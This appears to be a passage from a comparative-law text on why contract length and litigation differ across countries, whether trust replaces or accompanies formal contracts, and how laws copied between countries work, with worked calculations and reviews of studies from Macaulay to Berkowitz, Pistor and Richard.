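Cooter and Ginsburg report a correlation of 0.52 between the length of the laws and the length of the agreements. The table is small enough to check this by hand. Let $x$ be the length of a country's law and $y$ the average length of its agreements. The averages over the thirteen countries are 6,425 and 2,075 words. Multiplying each country's two distances from those averages and adding up the results gives 18.46 million. Adding up the squared distances gives 325.2 million for the laws and 3.79 million for the agreements. The correlation is therefore

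$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \; \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}} = \frac{18.46}{\sqrt{325.2 \times 3.79}} \approx 0.53.$$

This is almost exactly the published figure, but it depends a good deal on two countries. The correlation rises to 0.70 without the United Kingdom, whose law is extremely long but whose agreements are only a little longer than average. It falls to 0.44 without Luxembourg, for which Cooter and Ginsburg had only two agreements. With thirteen countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and the full-sample correlation is just below that.

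The relationship is also weak in practical terms. An extra 1,000 words of legislation goes with only about 57 more words in the average agreement. Britain's law is 40 times as long as Norway's, but its agreements are only one and a half times as long.

Even a weak positive link is some evidence against the idea that a detailed statute leaves the parties less to write. Hill and King's argument and van Hecke's point about codes are close to that idea, but they concern the quality of the default rules more than the number of words. A short, clear code could therefore still save drafting where a long statute does not.

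The companies signed these agreements before the national laws existed, so they could not have relied on those laws to keep the agreements short. Cooter and Ginsburg acknowledge that this prevents direct conclusions about how contracts respond to legislation. But the laws cannot have lengthened the agreements either, which suggests that something else in each country affected both the laws and the agreements.

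Cooter and Ginsburg think lawyers are part of the answer. Lawyers who charge by the hour gain from longer documents, and even those who charge a fixed fee may prefer more complicated documents than their clients would write. In these countries, each extra lawyer per 10,000 people was associated with about 64 more words in the average agreement. The draft reports that the number of lawyers explains 57 per cent of the variation in length, but recalculating from the table gives only 30 per cent. Causation could also run the other way, because a country with complicated contracts needs more lawyers. Luxembourg has the most lawyers per person and the longest agreements, but the sample includes only two agreements from there, so it is weak evidence.

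Cooter and Ginsburg followed their unpublished October 2002 draft with another unpublished version in June 2003. Ginsburg's *Constitutional Specificity, Unwritten Understandings and Constitutional Agreement* (2010) still cited it as a working paper.

*Fragmented Political Structures and Fragmented Law* compares pollution laws in the United States, Britain and Japan. The American Clean Air Act is almost nine times as long as the British air-pollution statute and 43 times as long as Japan's. Environmental law is very different from contract law, but American statutes and contracts are both very long, so legislation there does not seem to save private parties from writing out their own terms.

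The American constitution is short, though. It had 7,762 words in 1789, while Ginsburg counted the words in 501 national constitutions and found an average of 27,899 in common-law countries and 10,858 in civil-law ones. Many of the longest began as British acts of Parliament granting independence, so they followed the drafting habits of British statutes. Different people write constitutions, statutes and contracts, and each group has its own reasons for writing at length.

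### New York and English bonds

Government bonds allow a closer comparison between two common-law systems, because most international bonds are governed by New York or English law. Courts in both places read contracts in much the same way, by the plain meaning of the words. If lawyers wrote only what the courts required, clauses with the same purpose should have similar wording in both places.

In *Why Are (Some) New York Governing Law Provisions Longer and Less Intelligible*, Choi, Scott and Gulati examined the clauses that name the governing law in government bonds issued between 2000 and 2020. The New York clauses tended to be longer and more complex, with many more useless words, some of which made the clauses harder to understand and could lead to expensive lawsuits.

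The New York clauses were also slower to deal with a problem that arose in 2009, when new regulation in Europe and court decisions in the United States created a risk that a standard clause would not cover "non-contractual" claims (disputes that arise around a contract but not from its terms). Experts in both countries urged lawyers to revise the clause. Almost all English-law bonds quickly adopted wording that explicitly mentioned non-contractual matters. No New York bond in the sample adopted that wording, although some used other words to the same effect.

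Choi and colleagues suggest the difference comes from how law firms work. Several large English firms have departments that follow changes in the law and help other lawyers update their documents. Most American firms work deal by deal, and their lawyers concentrate on closing the deal, not on what will happen if it collapses. Even global firms have departments that follow English law but none for New York law.

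This case is evidence against the view that American lawyers write long clauses to prevent litigation, because the longer clause gave less certain protection and lawyers kept it after experts had warned them about it. Langbein's account may explain why American lawyers began to write so much, but they still do so because they copy from old documents.

Choi and colleagues stress that the evidence is preliminary. It concerns one clause that few negotiators care about, in one kind of contract, and lawyers might be much quicker to update terms that affect the price. The legal changes of 2009 also came from a regulation on one side of the Atlantic and from court decisions on the other, which may have made it easier for English lawyers to see what they had to do.

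### Anglo-American drafting abroad

Long contracts are no longer confined to English-speaking countries. Large cross-border deals in Europe now often use English-language contracts on the Anglo-American model, even when both companies come from civil-law countries. Langbein described one way this happens. American firms often insist on American law in foreign deals because it is familiar and litigating abroad is expensive and inconvenient. Their lawyers then bring their own drafts, and the other side's lawyers get used to them.

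A lawyer in Frankfurt may write a short contract for a local sale and a very long one for an international merger. Researchers who compare countries without accounting for the type of deal can easily mistake differences between deals for differences between countries.

Clauses can also lose their purpose when lawyers copy them into a contract under another country's law. American contracts often put warranty exclusions in capital letters because the Uniform Commercial Code requires some exclusions to be conspicuous. German law has no such requirement, so the capitals serve no purpose there. American contracts also often state that the written document is the whole agreement, to stop the parties from relying on earlier drafts and conversations, but a German court can still look at the negotiations to work out what the parties meant. Lawyers have also copied venture capital contracts from one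 country to another, and investors have sometimes had to change them to suit local law.

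## Do formal contracts replace trust or accompany it?

Formal contracts usually accompany trust. Businesses in the United States and South America rely first on knowing the other side and wanting to keep trading with it, and second on the law. Researchers disagree about whether people who trust each other write simpler or more elaborate contracts, and the answer seems to depend partly on whether the parties expect a court to enforce the contract. People in Japan seldom sue, and the country's shortage of lawyers and judges and the predictability of its courts are now better explanations for this than a cultural dislike of contracts and lawsuits, for which Japan was the standard example for decades.

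### How Wisconsin businesses used their contracts

Long American contracts often matter little once a deal is under way. Macaulay's *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963) reports interviews with 68 businesspeople and lawyers from six law firms and 43 companies, nearly all with plants in Wisconsin. Macaulay looked separately at how carefully they planned deals and whether they used the law to enforce them.

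Careful planning was common, at least for big deals. More than 100 lawyers worked on the 400-page contract for the sale of the Empire State Building. For everyday orders, companies printed standard terms on the back of their forms. But the buyer's form often contradicted the seller's, and clerks simply filed both. One packaging manufacturer checked samples of its orders from 1953 to 1956 and found that in 60 to 75 per cent of the sampled orders, the two sides had not agreed on terms or had not made a binding contract.

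Companies seldom used the law against each other. A seller could legally claim its lost profit when a buyer cancelled an order, yet all ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to be able to cancel if they paid for major expenses such as scrapped steel. All 17 salespeople he asked said they often had to accept such cancellations. None of the purchasing agents or sales managers had been involved in a contract case that went through trial.

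Companies had other ways to protect themselves. Many salespeople and purchasing agents had dealt with each other for five to 25 years. Buyers could hold back payment or future orders, and stories of bad behaviour spread through trade associations and country clubs. Insisting on a clause for every remote possibility delayed the sale and suggested distrust. Companies wanted detailed contracts when a failure could be disastrous, as when an airline buys aircraft. They went to court mostly when the relationship was already over. Car dealers who had lost their franchise often sued the manufacturer, because they had no future business with it to protect.

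Economists explain this kind of relational contracting by comparing what a company gains from breaking a promise with what it loses later. Suppose a supplier can gain $G$ by cheating a customer. The customer's business is worth $V$ a year to the supplier, and each year there is a probability $\delta$ that the relationship would otherwise continue. A formal contract adds damages of $D$, which the supplier expects to pay with probability $q$. The supplier keeps the promise if

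$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,V + qD \ge G.$$

Suppose a supplier would gain $100,000 by cheating a customer who is worth $30,000 a year (the numbers are invented). If the relationship has an 80 per cent chance of continuing each year, future business is worth $120,000, so the supplier behaves well without a contract. With a 70 per cent chance, future business is worth only $70,000. A contract with damages of $100,000 makes up the difference if the supplier thinks there is at least a 30 per cent chance of having to pay. If poor courts reduce that chance to 10 per cent, the contract makes no difference to the supplier's behaviour. If there is no future business at all, the contract works only if enforcement is certain, and it hardly ever is.

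Macaulay called his study preliminary, and it left out whole industries, such as food and textiles. Bozovic and Hadfield later repeated the study with another small sample of American companies. These companies also relied on informal enforcement, but they wrote contracts to suit each deal, often amended them, consulted them when problems arose and took legal advice. A contract can evidently serve as a shared record of who should do what, even if nobody intends to sue over it. Macaulay had noticed something similar inside large corporations, where the production manager learned from a detailed contract what the sales manager had promised.

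### Why Japan has few lawsuits

The Japanese legal scholar Takeyoshi Kawashima, writing about contracts in Japan at about the same time, argued that most Japanese did not think of their relationships in terms of rights and duties that apply to everyone. He thought they preferred vague commitments that they could adjust later, and regarded lawsuits as a threat to social harmony. He expected these attitudes to fade as Japan modernised.

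Haley (2008) points out in *Rethinking Contract Practice and Law in Japan* that Kawashima based his account of contracts on personal experience and anecdotes. Macaulay had found much the same informality in Wisconsin, so informality alone is not evidence of a distinctively Japanese attitude.

Surveys gave Kawashima mixed support. *Taking Kawashima Seriously* (Miyazawa 1987) reviews two surveys, from 1971 and 1976, of about 1,000 Tokyo-area residents each. In both, 89 per cent thought a contract should be as detailed as possible to prevent disputes, but more than 60 per cent would discuss with the other side whether to ignore a contract that no longer suited the situation, as Macaulay's purchasing agents did. The share who would sue immediately if someone violated their rights fell from 23 to 11 per cent in five years. Deep-rooted attitudes are unlikely to change that quickly, so the question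 was either unreliable or measuring something else. About 59 per cent agreed that people who sue usually lose money even when they win, so at least some of the reluctance was about cost.

#### Haley's and Ramseyer's explanations

John Haley, an American scholar of Japanese law, argued in 1978 that the Japanese sued less because the courts were hard to use. Japan had few judges and lawyers, and its courts had little power to enforce their orders. The government and the legal profession controlled the supply of lawyers through an examination that only about 500 of some 20,000 candidates could pass each year. Kawashima had taken the small number of lawyers as a sign that few people wanted them. Haley also noted that the Japanese had gone to court more often before the Second World War than after it, which does not fit the idea that their culture was slowly becoming less averse to lawsuits.

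In *The Rational Litigant*, Ramseyer and Nakazato (1989) gave almost the opposite explanation, that the Japanese rarely sue because their courts work well. Japanese judges all train at the same institute, civil cases have no juries, and a published formula standardises damages. Both sides can therefore guess what a court would award and settle for that amount without a trial.

Suppose a road accident victim expects to win $E_v$ in court and to spend $c_v$ on the case, while the insurer expects to pay $E_i$ and to spend $c_i$. They can settle if the least the victim will accept is no more than the most the insurer will pay:

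$$E_v - c_v \le E_i + c_i.$$

If the victim and the other side both expect a court to award ¥5 million, and a trial would cost each of them ¥1 million, any settlement between ¥4 million and ¥6 million suits them both. If the victim instead expects ¥8 million, the victim will want at least ¥7 million, which is more than the other side will pay, and they will end up in court.

Ramseyer and Nakazato found that settlements after traffic accidents were close to what courts awarded. They took this as evidence against Haley, since victims who could not afford to sue should have accepted less. This is a good argument if court costs mainly burden victims. If they burden insurers as much, settlements will still tend to be near the expected award, however expensive the courts are. Awards for traffic accidents are also unusually predictable because of the damages formula, so the result may not apply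 to business contracts.

#### The rise in lawsuits after 1990

New lawsuits in Japan's district courts rose from about 112,000 in 1986 to 146,000 in 2001, which let researchers test these theories. Ginsburg and Hoetker (2006), in *The Unreluctant Litigant*, compared Japan's 47 prefectures over those years. They estimated how many lawsuits each additional lawyer or judge produced, allowing for the possibility that lawyers move to places with more lawsuits. They also estimated the effect of a 1998 reform that sped up trials and made it easier to obtain evidence from the other side.

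| Change between 1986 and 2001 | Estimated effect | Extra lawsuits in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,030 more lawyers | About 2 lawsuits per lawyer | 8,600 |
| 124 more district-court judges | About 21 lawsuits per judge | 2,600 |
| Reform of civil procedure | 7 lawsuits per 100,000 people | 8,900 |

Together these come to about 20,000 lawsuits, or roughly three-fifths of the rise. Lawsuits also increased in prefectures where incomes were falling, probably because hard times break up business relationships. These findings support Haley. If modern attitudes were the cause, people in the most urban prefectures should have been more likely to sue, but the researchers found no clear sign of this once they allowed for these factors.

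Living in a city is a crude measure of modern attitudes, though, as Ginsburg and Hoetker accept. Their study also covers only changes within Japan, so it cannot show why Japan has fewer lawsuits than the United States. Japanese courts seem to have been about equally predictable throughout the period, so predictability cannot explain the rise in lawsuits, but it could still explain why the number was low to begin with.

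A second surge is even harder to attribute to culture. Colombo and Shimizu (2016), in *Litigation or Litigiousness*, report that new civil cases in the lower courts rose from 488,000 in 2005 to 894,000 in 2009, then fell to 564,000 by 2012. They trace the surge mainly to a January 2006 Supreme Court decision that let borrowers reclaim interest above the legal limit. A new law that took effect in 2010 removed the source of the disputes.

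The surge also fits poorly with Ramseyer's theory, because lawsuits increased enormously even though courts had become very predictable on this question. Lenders did not refund borrowers voluntarily, since many would never ask, but they settled once a borrower sued. Predictable courts may therefore prevent trials more than they prevent lawsuits, especially where one side gains by waiting.

Japan still has very few lawyers and judges. In 2013 it had one lawyer for every 3,786 people, compared with one for every 509 in Germany and 269 in the United States, and it also had fewer judges per person. But Haley argues in his 2008 article that Japanese judges and contract law make enforcement more certain than in the United States, although American courts are better at making losers pay. This brings him much closer to Ramseyer and leaves little for a cultural dislike of contracts to explain.

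### Asking people whether they like contracts

Surveys of negotiators include direct questions about contracts, but most have very small samples for each country. The best known, Jeswald Salacuse's *Ten Ways That Culture Affects Negotiating Style* (1998), surveyed 310 people and compared 12 nationalities. Asked whether the goal of a negotiation was a contract or a relationship, 74 per cent of Spanish respondents chose a contract, compared with 33 per cent of Indians. Americans (54 per cent) and Japanese (55 per cent) were almost the same, despite the two countries' reputations.

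Salacuse also asked whether people preferred a general agreement or a specific one. Most in every group preferred a specific one, but 45.5 per cent of both Japanese and Germans wanted a general one, compared with 22 per cent of Americans and 11 per cent of the British. The German result fits the brevity of German contracts, but the Japanese and German figures each represent only five people out of eleven.

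The groups ranged from 41 Americans to nine Indians and nine Brazilians. The widest gap on the first question, between Spain and India, comes from 14 of 19 people in one group and 3 of 9 in the other. Two groups of those sizes from the same population would differ at least that much by chance nearly one time in ten, and a gap that large is more likely to appear somewhere among 66 pairs of nationalities. The figures are therefore too weak to rank countries, although negotiation trainers often use them to do so.

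Stefanidis, Banai and colleagues (2016), in *Germanic vs Turkic Negotiators' Ethical Propensity and Formal Contracts*, surveyed much larger samples of 679 negotiators in Austria, Germany and Luxembourg and 745 in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Turkey. The Germanic negotiators were significantly more in favour of signing formal contracts. But the two groups of countries differ in their courts as well as their cultures, and people who expect a court to ignore a contract have little reason to want one.

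The same research group then extended its comparison to 16 countries. *Managers' dispositions toward formal contracts* (Stefanidis, Banai and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,652 managers and found that they approved of formal contracts more where institutions enforced them well. This link was much weaker among managers with idealistic views on ethics.

This is better evidence that attitudes to contracts reflect how well contracts work. But the quality of enforcement varies only between countries, so the study has 16 cases for this comparison, however many managers it includes. Countries with good courts also tend to be richer. Approving of contracts also differs from using them. Macaulay's purchasing agents used forms full of legal terms every day and rarely read them.

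### Firms in six South American countries

In *Transactional Governance Structures*, Francis, Karalashvili and Murrell (2021) studied business practice instead, using answers from 3,430 firms in six South American countries. The samples were designed to represent each country's registered private firms with at least five employees, excluding farming and extraction. Each firm rated how well six means, from personal trust between the two sides to the legal system, helped to ensure that agreements were kept.

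The economists then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups firms by similar combinations of answers without defining the groups in advance. The largest group relied only on personal trust and both sides' interest in continuing to trade. Every other group relied on these too but added outsiders such as courts, so no group relied on law alone. Relationships and formal institutions rarely substituted for each other. Social clubs and cultural groups, which many economists have studied as private enforcers, mattered little.

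Firms were more likely to involve an outsider when the conditions affecting their dealings with suppliers were uncertain. This fits the formula above, because a sudden change in prices or supply can make cheating worth more than the future relationship. The finding also suggests that firms turn to courts and other outsiders to settle questions they did not foresee when they made their agreement.

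The use of legal institutions varied more between regions of the same country than between countries. This is surprising, because each country sets its contract law nationally. Regional differences in court quality or industry may explain it. A national average would be a poor guide to how a firm in a particular city enforces its agreements.

The sample cannot show how much common-law and civil-law countries differ, because South American countries mostly belong to the French branch of civil law. It also leaves out unregistered and very small firms, which probably use courts least. Including them would make reliance on relationships look even more common.

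### Venture capital and bonds

If trust and contracts are substitutes, people who trust each other more should write simpler contracts, because they have less to guard against. If they are complements, people with more trust should write more elaborate contracts, because drafting is expensive and only worth paying for if you expect the other side to honor the contract or the courts to enforce it. The relationship therefore depends heavily on whether people take enforcement for granted.

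Bottazzi, Da Rin and Hellmann (2011), in *The Importance of Trust for Investment*, tested this on venture capital, money invested in young companies in return for a share of them. They surveyed European investment firms, and 108 gave details of 1,277 deals made between 1998 and 2001. They measured trust with Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, which had asked people in each country how much they trusted the people of other countries.

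Trust had a large effect on whether a deal happened. A rise of one percentage point in the share of people who highly trusted another nation was associated with a 7 per cent higher chance that an investor would back a company there. The researchers accounted for distance, language and legal differences. The effect remained when they also accounted for tourism and Eurovision Song Contest votes, to separate trusting a nation from merely liking it. The effect was smaller, but still clear, for investors with doctorates or work experience in the United States.

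Investors also wrote more elaborate contracts where trust was higher. They included more clauses that gave them extra powers if the company missed its targets, such as taking control of the board, closing the company or dismissing the founder. The link between trust and these clauses was strongest where the company's country enforced the law well. This supports the complements hypothesis. The contracts cannot have caused the trust, because venture capital is too small an industry to change how nations see each other.

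However, these clauses do more than protect against dishonesty. They give the investor control only after poor results and leave the founder in charge after good ones, so a trusting investor might prefer them to having control from the start. The finding may therefore contradict the substitutes hypothesis less than it first appears to.

Research on bond contracts found the opposite. Brockman, El Ghoul and colleagues (2020), in *Does social trust affect international contracting*, studied foreign companies that issued bonds in the United States. Lenders often protect themselves with covenants, clauses that restrict borrowers from actions such as taking on more debt. Companies from countries with high generalised trust had to accept fewer covenants. Companies from low-trust countries paid more to borrow, but the penalty was smaller when their bonds had covenants, so these formal promises seem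 to have made up for some of the missing trust.

Bottazzi's reasoning could explain the difference. New York law usually governs bonds sold in the United States, so lenders can expect a capable court to uphold the covenants wherever the borrower comes from. European venture capitalists depended more on the courts of the company's own country. But trust reduced covenants most among companies from countries with weak institutions, where lenders would have the most trouble collecting even with an American judgment. If doubts about enforcement made covenants pointless, lenders should have been least likely to add them for distrusted borrowers from those countries.

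The parties' relationship may also matter. Bondholders are often numerous and have little contact with the company, so their contract has to protect them from the start. A venture capitalist works closely with a founder for years and can use the contract to divide decisions between them. The venture capital study measures how far one nation trusts another, and the bond study measures social trust in the borrower's home country, so neither measures trust between people who know each other. Macaulay's salespeople and purchasing agents trusted particular people they had known for years. That kind of trust can make a contract unnecessary, even if trust between strangers makes people more willing to write one.

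## What happens when a law is copied from one country to another?

A copied law usually keeps most of its wording but often works differently in its new country. Legal scholars have argued about this since the 1970s, partly over facts and partly over what it means for two countries to have the same law, which no evidence can settle. Rules that shift power between organised groups, such as those on strikes, seem harder to copy than rules on sales or dismissal. Countries that adapted foreign law, or already knew it, have more effective courts and less corruption on average than countries that did neither. But most of them were also rich or had many European settlers, so it is hard to tell how much the copying itself mattered.

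### Watson's case for copying

The Scottish legal historian Alan Watson argued in *Legal Transplants* (1993, first published in 1974) that law mostly changes by borrowing, and that a rule can thrive in a society very different from the one that produced it. This challenged the idea that a nation's law expresses the spirit of its people. One of his earliest examples is a rule about oxen that appears in both the laws of Eshnunna, a Mesopotamian city, and the Book of Exodus. If one man's ox gores another's to death, the owners divide the price of the live ox and share the dead one. Two peoples are unlikely to have invented such a specific solution separately.

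Watson also compared rules on sales. Suppose a buyer agrees on Monday to buy a particular horse and collect it on Friday, and lightning kills the horse on Wednesday. The answers differ even among legal systems that draw on the same Roman texts:

| Legal system | When the buyer becomes the owner | Who bears the loss of the horse |
|---|---|---|
| Roman law | On delivery | Buyer |
| French code | On agreement | Buyer |
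| German code | On delivery | Seller |
| Swiss code | On delivery | Buyer |

France, Germany and Switzerland traded in much the same way, so their commercial needs can hardly explain the differences between their laws. Watson looked instead at which earlier jurists the drafters had read, and he thought chance also played a large part.

This is a strong argument against the view that every rule fits its society, but it works best for default rules. Merchants can replace a default rule they dislike with their own contract terms, so a badly fitting one does little harm.

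Watson attributed legal borrowing to lawyers' habit of arguing from authority. He later added that copying saves lawmakers the effort of thinking, and that the borrowed law may not serve the society or even its rulers.

### Kidneys and carburettors

Otto Kahn-Freund, a German-born labour lawyer at Oxford, wanted to know why some laws are easier to borrow than others. His *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (1974) places laws on a scale from those that transfer like a carburettor, which a mechanic only has to fit properly into another car, to those that transfer like a kidney, which the new body may reject.

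Montesquieu argued in 1748 that one nation's laws would suit another only by a great coincidence, because laws depend on climate, religion, trade, customs and government. Kahn-Freund thought that industry, cities and television had weakened most of these obstacles, and that people in Manchester and Yokohama now lived in similar flats and had similar accidents at work. But he thought political differences had grown. Some countries were dictatorships, and democracies divided power between governments, parliaments and courts in different ways. Trade unions, employers, churches and the legal profession had more influence over law in some countries than in others. He concluded that a law is hard to move if it depends on who holds power in its home country.

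Kahn-Freund used family law to test Montesquieu's view that one country's laws rarely suit another, because marriage is closely tied to religion and custom. England had nevertheless based much of its 1969 divorce reform on Australian and New Zealand law. Neighbouring Ireland still banned divorce in its constitution, which Kahn-Freund attributed to the political power of the Catholic Church. Irish voters removed the ban in 1995, by which time the Church had become much weaker.

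Court procedure was harder to transfer. Nineteenth-century liberals brought the English jury to France and Germany, where lawyers hated it because it upset the division of work between judges and advocates. Germany replaced it with mixed panels of judges and laypeople in 1924, and France did the same in stages by 1941. Kahn-Freund also doubted that Germany would ever let a single judge try major civil cases, but single judges have heard many of them since 2002.

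This theory is weak because almost any failure can be blamed on somebody's power. Britain accepted international rules on shipping documents but refused equally technical ones on cheques and bills of exchange. Kahn-Freund attributed the refusal to the legal profession's influence and its pride in a successful 1882 statute. He may be right, but the refusal would have been difficult to predict from his scale.

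### Britain's Industrial Relations Act

The theory worked better for Britain's Industrial Relations Act of 1971, which Kahn-Freund discussed while it was still in force. The Act borrowed from several countries to try to reduce strikes. It is a useful test of the theory because some parts failed while another lasted.

Britain's rules on registering trade unions resembled Australia's. An Australian union had to register to take full part in compulsory arbitration, in which an official body settles disputes over pay. Britain had no compulsory arbitration, so its unions had much less reason to register, and most refused.

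American law inspired the British Act's rules treating agreements between unions and employers as binding contracts. In the United States these agreements were usually formal documents for a single plant. British ones were often resolutions of a permanent joint committee that kept bargaining, and they relied on unwritten custom. The Act presumed that a written agreement was legally binding unless it contained a sentence to the contrary, so unions and employers routinely added one.

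The Act also allowed a court to order a pause or a ballot if a strike threatened the national economy. Britain had always left that judgement to ministers, who answer to Parliament. When the government asked for such orders in a 1972 railway dispute, the court accepted the word of two senior officials that the damage would be serious. The railway workers then voted by a large majority for further action.

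Britain's Industrial Relations Act 1971 gave individual workers a claim against unfair dismissal. This was a weak version of German law, which had reached Britain through a recommendation of the International Labour Organisation. German workers could get their jobs back, but British workers could only get compensation, because English lawyers had long held that courts should not force anyone to continue an employment contract. A new government repealed the Act in 1974 but kept the protection against dismissal, which still exists.

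Kahn-Freund argued that standards protecting individual workers transfer between countries far more easily than rules on unions and strikes, and what happened to the Act fits this well. But the main obstacle may have been the unions' power at the time, rather than the Act's foreign origin. In 1969 a Labour government abandoned a home-grown plan for strike ballots and cooling-off periods after the unions objected. In the 1980s, when the unions were much weaker, Parliament made them hold ballots before strikes, and by 1990 it had outlawed the closed shop, in which a workplace employs only union members.

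### Can a rule keep its meaning?

The comparative lawyer Pierre Legrand argues in *The Impossibility of ‘Legal Transplants’* (1997) that laws cannot be moved between countries. In his view, a rule consists of its words and the meaning readers give them. Readers bring the assumptions of their own legal culture, so only the words can cross a border.

Two countries can have the same ban on stealing and still disagree about whether a villager who grazes too many animals on common land is a thief, because the answer depends on how each society thinks about property. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) use this example in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*. They also describe how, after China adopted Western company law in the early twentieth century, many firms called themselves limited liability companies but remained unincorporated family businesses.

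Watson replied that he had long accepted that a borrowed rule is not the same as it was in its home country. He thought he and Legrand were mostly using the word "transplant" in different senses, and he was largely right. If two countries passed an identical law and their courts decided 30 out of 100 identical cases differently, Watson would call this a transplant and Legrand would not, though they could agree on the figures.

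Legrand also makes the factual claim that common-law and civil-law lawyers think in ways too different to reconcile. The evidence for this is thin. In the experiments described earlier, Polish and Brazilian legal professionals decided the same cases in much the same way. However, both countries belong to the civil-law tradition, and the experiments used questionnaires, not real court cases. Teubner (1998), in *Legal Irritants*, objects that Legrand cannot explain why so many laws have moved quickly and smoothly between Western countries.

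Watson and Kahn-Freund also disagree about facts, partly because they studied different things. Watson mostly followed private law rules over centuries and asked whether they survived. Kahn-Freund looked at labour law and procedure, and asked whether they did what lawmakers wanted. A rule can survive for centuries without having much effect. Teubner cites William Ewald's research on the American Revolution, which supports both men. American private law changed roughly as Watson would expect, while politics transformed public law.

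### Good faith in English law

Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist, calls a rule copied from another country an "irritant". He thinks "transplant" is the wrong word because it suggests that the new country must either accept the rule or reject it. Lawyers there have to interpret the rule in their own terms, which changes both the rule and the law around it. The businesses or officials it affects then react in their own way, and this creates new problems for the lawyers.

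Good faith is one example. A 1993 EU directive made a term in a consumer contract unfair if, "contrary to the requirement of good faith", it tilts the contract heavily against the consumer. Britain had to adopt this rule as a member state, although English law had no general principle of good faith in contracts. In 1992 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had called a duty to negotiate in good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties".

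German courts had been using good faith for most of the century. They relied on it to stop people from abusing their rights, to rewrite contracts after drastic events, and to add duties that the contract did not mention, such as sharing information. Law professors then organised these decisions into an elaborate system of doctrines.

Teubner predicted that English judges would work out the requirements of good faith case by case, for familiar relationships such as landlord and tenant or doctor and patient, instead of copying the German system. He also expected the clause to affect business differently. German firms tend to have long-term ties with their banks, workers and suppliers, and good faith supports that cooperation. British firms depend more on competition and managers' authority, so he thought British courts could not use the clause to create trust and would use it to forbid abuses.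 The same words would therefore make the two countries' laws differ in new ways.

Teubner was right about much of this. In 2001 the House of Lords read the clause as requiring fair and open dealing with consumers, and Parliament kept the wording in the law that has governed consumer contracts since 2015. Since a High Court decision in 2013, judges have also found a duty of good faith in some long-term commercial contracts, including the Post Office's contracts with the people who ran its branches. They have not adopted a general duty like Germany's, but they justify these decisions by calling the contracts "relational", the sort of abstract category Teubner thought English judges would avoid. They also drew on American, Canadian and Australian law, so the directive was not the only influence.

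Teubner's evidence about the economy is weaker. He thought British judges were suspicious of standard terms used across a whole industry, and cited a 1983 case about defective cabbage seed. The seller's terms limited its liability to the price of the seed, as every seed merchant's terms had done for years. But Lord Bridge, who gave the leading judgment, thought this industry-wide use was ambiguous on its own. He relied more on evidence that merchants usually paid farmers more than the limit when a claim seemed justified.

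### Japan's civil code

Japan is the standard example of successful borrowing. After 1868 its new government wanted Western-style law, partly to persuade foreign powers to give up the treaties that exempted their citizens from Japanese courts. It reorganised the courts in the 1870s, and judges began introducing Western ideas case by case before there was a code.

A French adviser, Gustave Boissonade, drafted much of Japan's first civil code. Critics complained that it would destroy the traditional family, and in 1892 parliament postponed it. Three Japanese scholars then wrote a new code after comparing the laws of many countries. They relied mostly on German drafts but left room for local custom, and the code took effect in 1898. John Henry Wigmore, an American lawyer who studied Japanese law at the time, concluded that the new codes did not conflict with existing custom.

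The process took Japan about thirty years, and the result was uneven. The drafters changed the foreign rules on family and inheritance more than the rest, but Kahn-Freund reports that these rules still had little effect on how families lived before the First World War. The code has nevertheless lasted, with many amendments, and Japanese courts today are known for being predictable.

Colombia copied Spain's 1829 commercial code with few changes, and its legislative records contain no reasons for them. It left out the requirement, then normal in Europe, that the state approve each new corporation. It added the requirement late in the century, when it was copying from Chile, although most other countries had relaxed theirs by then. Colombia had few trained lawyers, and they may not have considered what the rule was for.

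### Measuring the transplant effect

Berkowitz and colleagues tested whether this difference in method has lasting effects. They studied 49 non-socialist countries and classed ten, including England, France, Germany and the United States, as having developed their own law. The other 39 had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth century. The researchers called 11 of these countries receptive because they had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or their people already knew its basic principles. The remaining 28 met neither condition.

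They measured "legality", meaning how well legal institutions work, with five ratings from the 1980s and 1990s. The ratings cover the efficiency of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that the government will seize property or break contracts. Each runs from 0 to 10, and a statistical method combined them into one index on which the average country scored 16.05, with a standard deviation of 4.32. The researchers' main result, with rounded figures, was

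$$\text{Legality} = 16.7 - 3.0\,U - 2.1\,F + 4.3\,O.$$

$U$ is 1 for an unreceptive country, $F$ is 1 for a country with French law and $O$ is 1 for a member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Each is 0 otherwise. Colombia was unreceptive, had French law and was not an OECD member, so the formula gives it 11.6. If it had been receptive, the figure would be 14.6.

Countries that copied law unreceptively scored 70 per cent of a standard deviation lower, compared with 48 per cent lower for countries with French law. Countries that received foreign law well did no worse than those that made their own. The results for English, German and Scandinavian law were statistically indistinguishable. Berkowitz and colleagues conclude that the way a country received its law matters more than which legal family it came from, contrary to the advice that some economists drew from legal origins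 theory.

Better legality also went with higher income. Together, the two results imply that income in unreceptive countries would otherwise have been about 2.7 times as high. For Colombia, that would have meant a 1994 income per person of about $3,800 instead of $1,400. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range of about 1.5 to 5 times, or $2,000 to $7,000 for Colombia.

The comparison with legal family is also uncertain. The two effects differ by about 0.96 points, which is as large as the standard error of the transplant effect alone. The gap was wider in a second set of ratings, from 1997 and 1998 (87 per cent of a standard deviation against 35), so the ranking is probably right, but not firmly established.

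#### Who counted as receptive

Seven of the eleven receptive countries qualified because their people already knew the law: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Ireland and three countries that Napoleon's France had ruled (Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands). For the settler colonies, the researchers based this judgment on the European settlers, not the Indigenous peoples whose land the settlers took. As with colonial law in general, it is hard to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of everything else the settlers brought.

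Only Argentina, Chile, Israel and Japan qualified purely by adapting foreign law. The evidence for careful adaptation, which is the part of the finding a government could use, therefore comes mostly from these four countries.

Classifying countries as receptive or unreceptive also required judgement, and the researchers knew how each country had turned out. They classed Thailand and Turkey as unreceptive, although Thailand was never a colony and wrote its codes with French and Belgian advisers, and Turkey chose Swiss law for itself. They did the same with Mexico, although its 1870 civil code drew on several models and on local legal practice. They tested some of these choices, and the transplant effect grew slightly when they treated Mexico, Spain and Portugal as half receptive.

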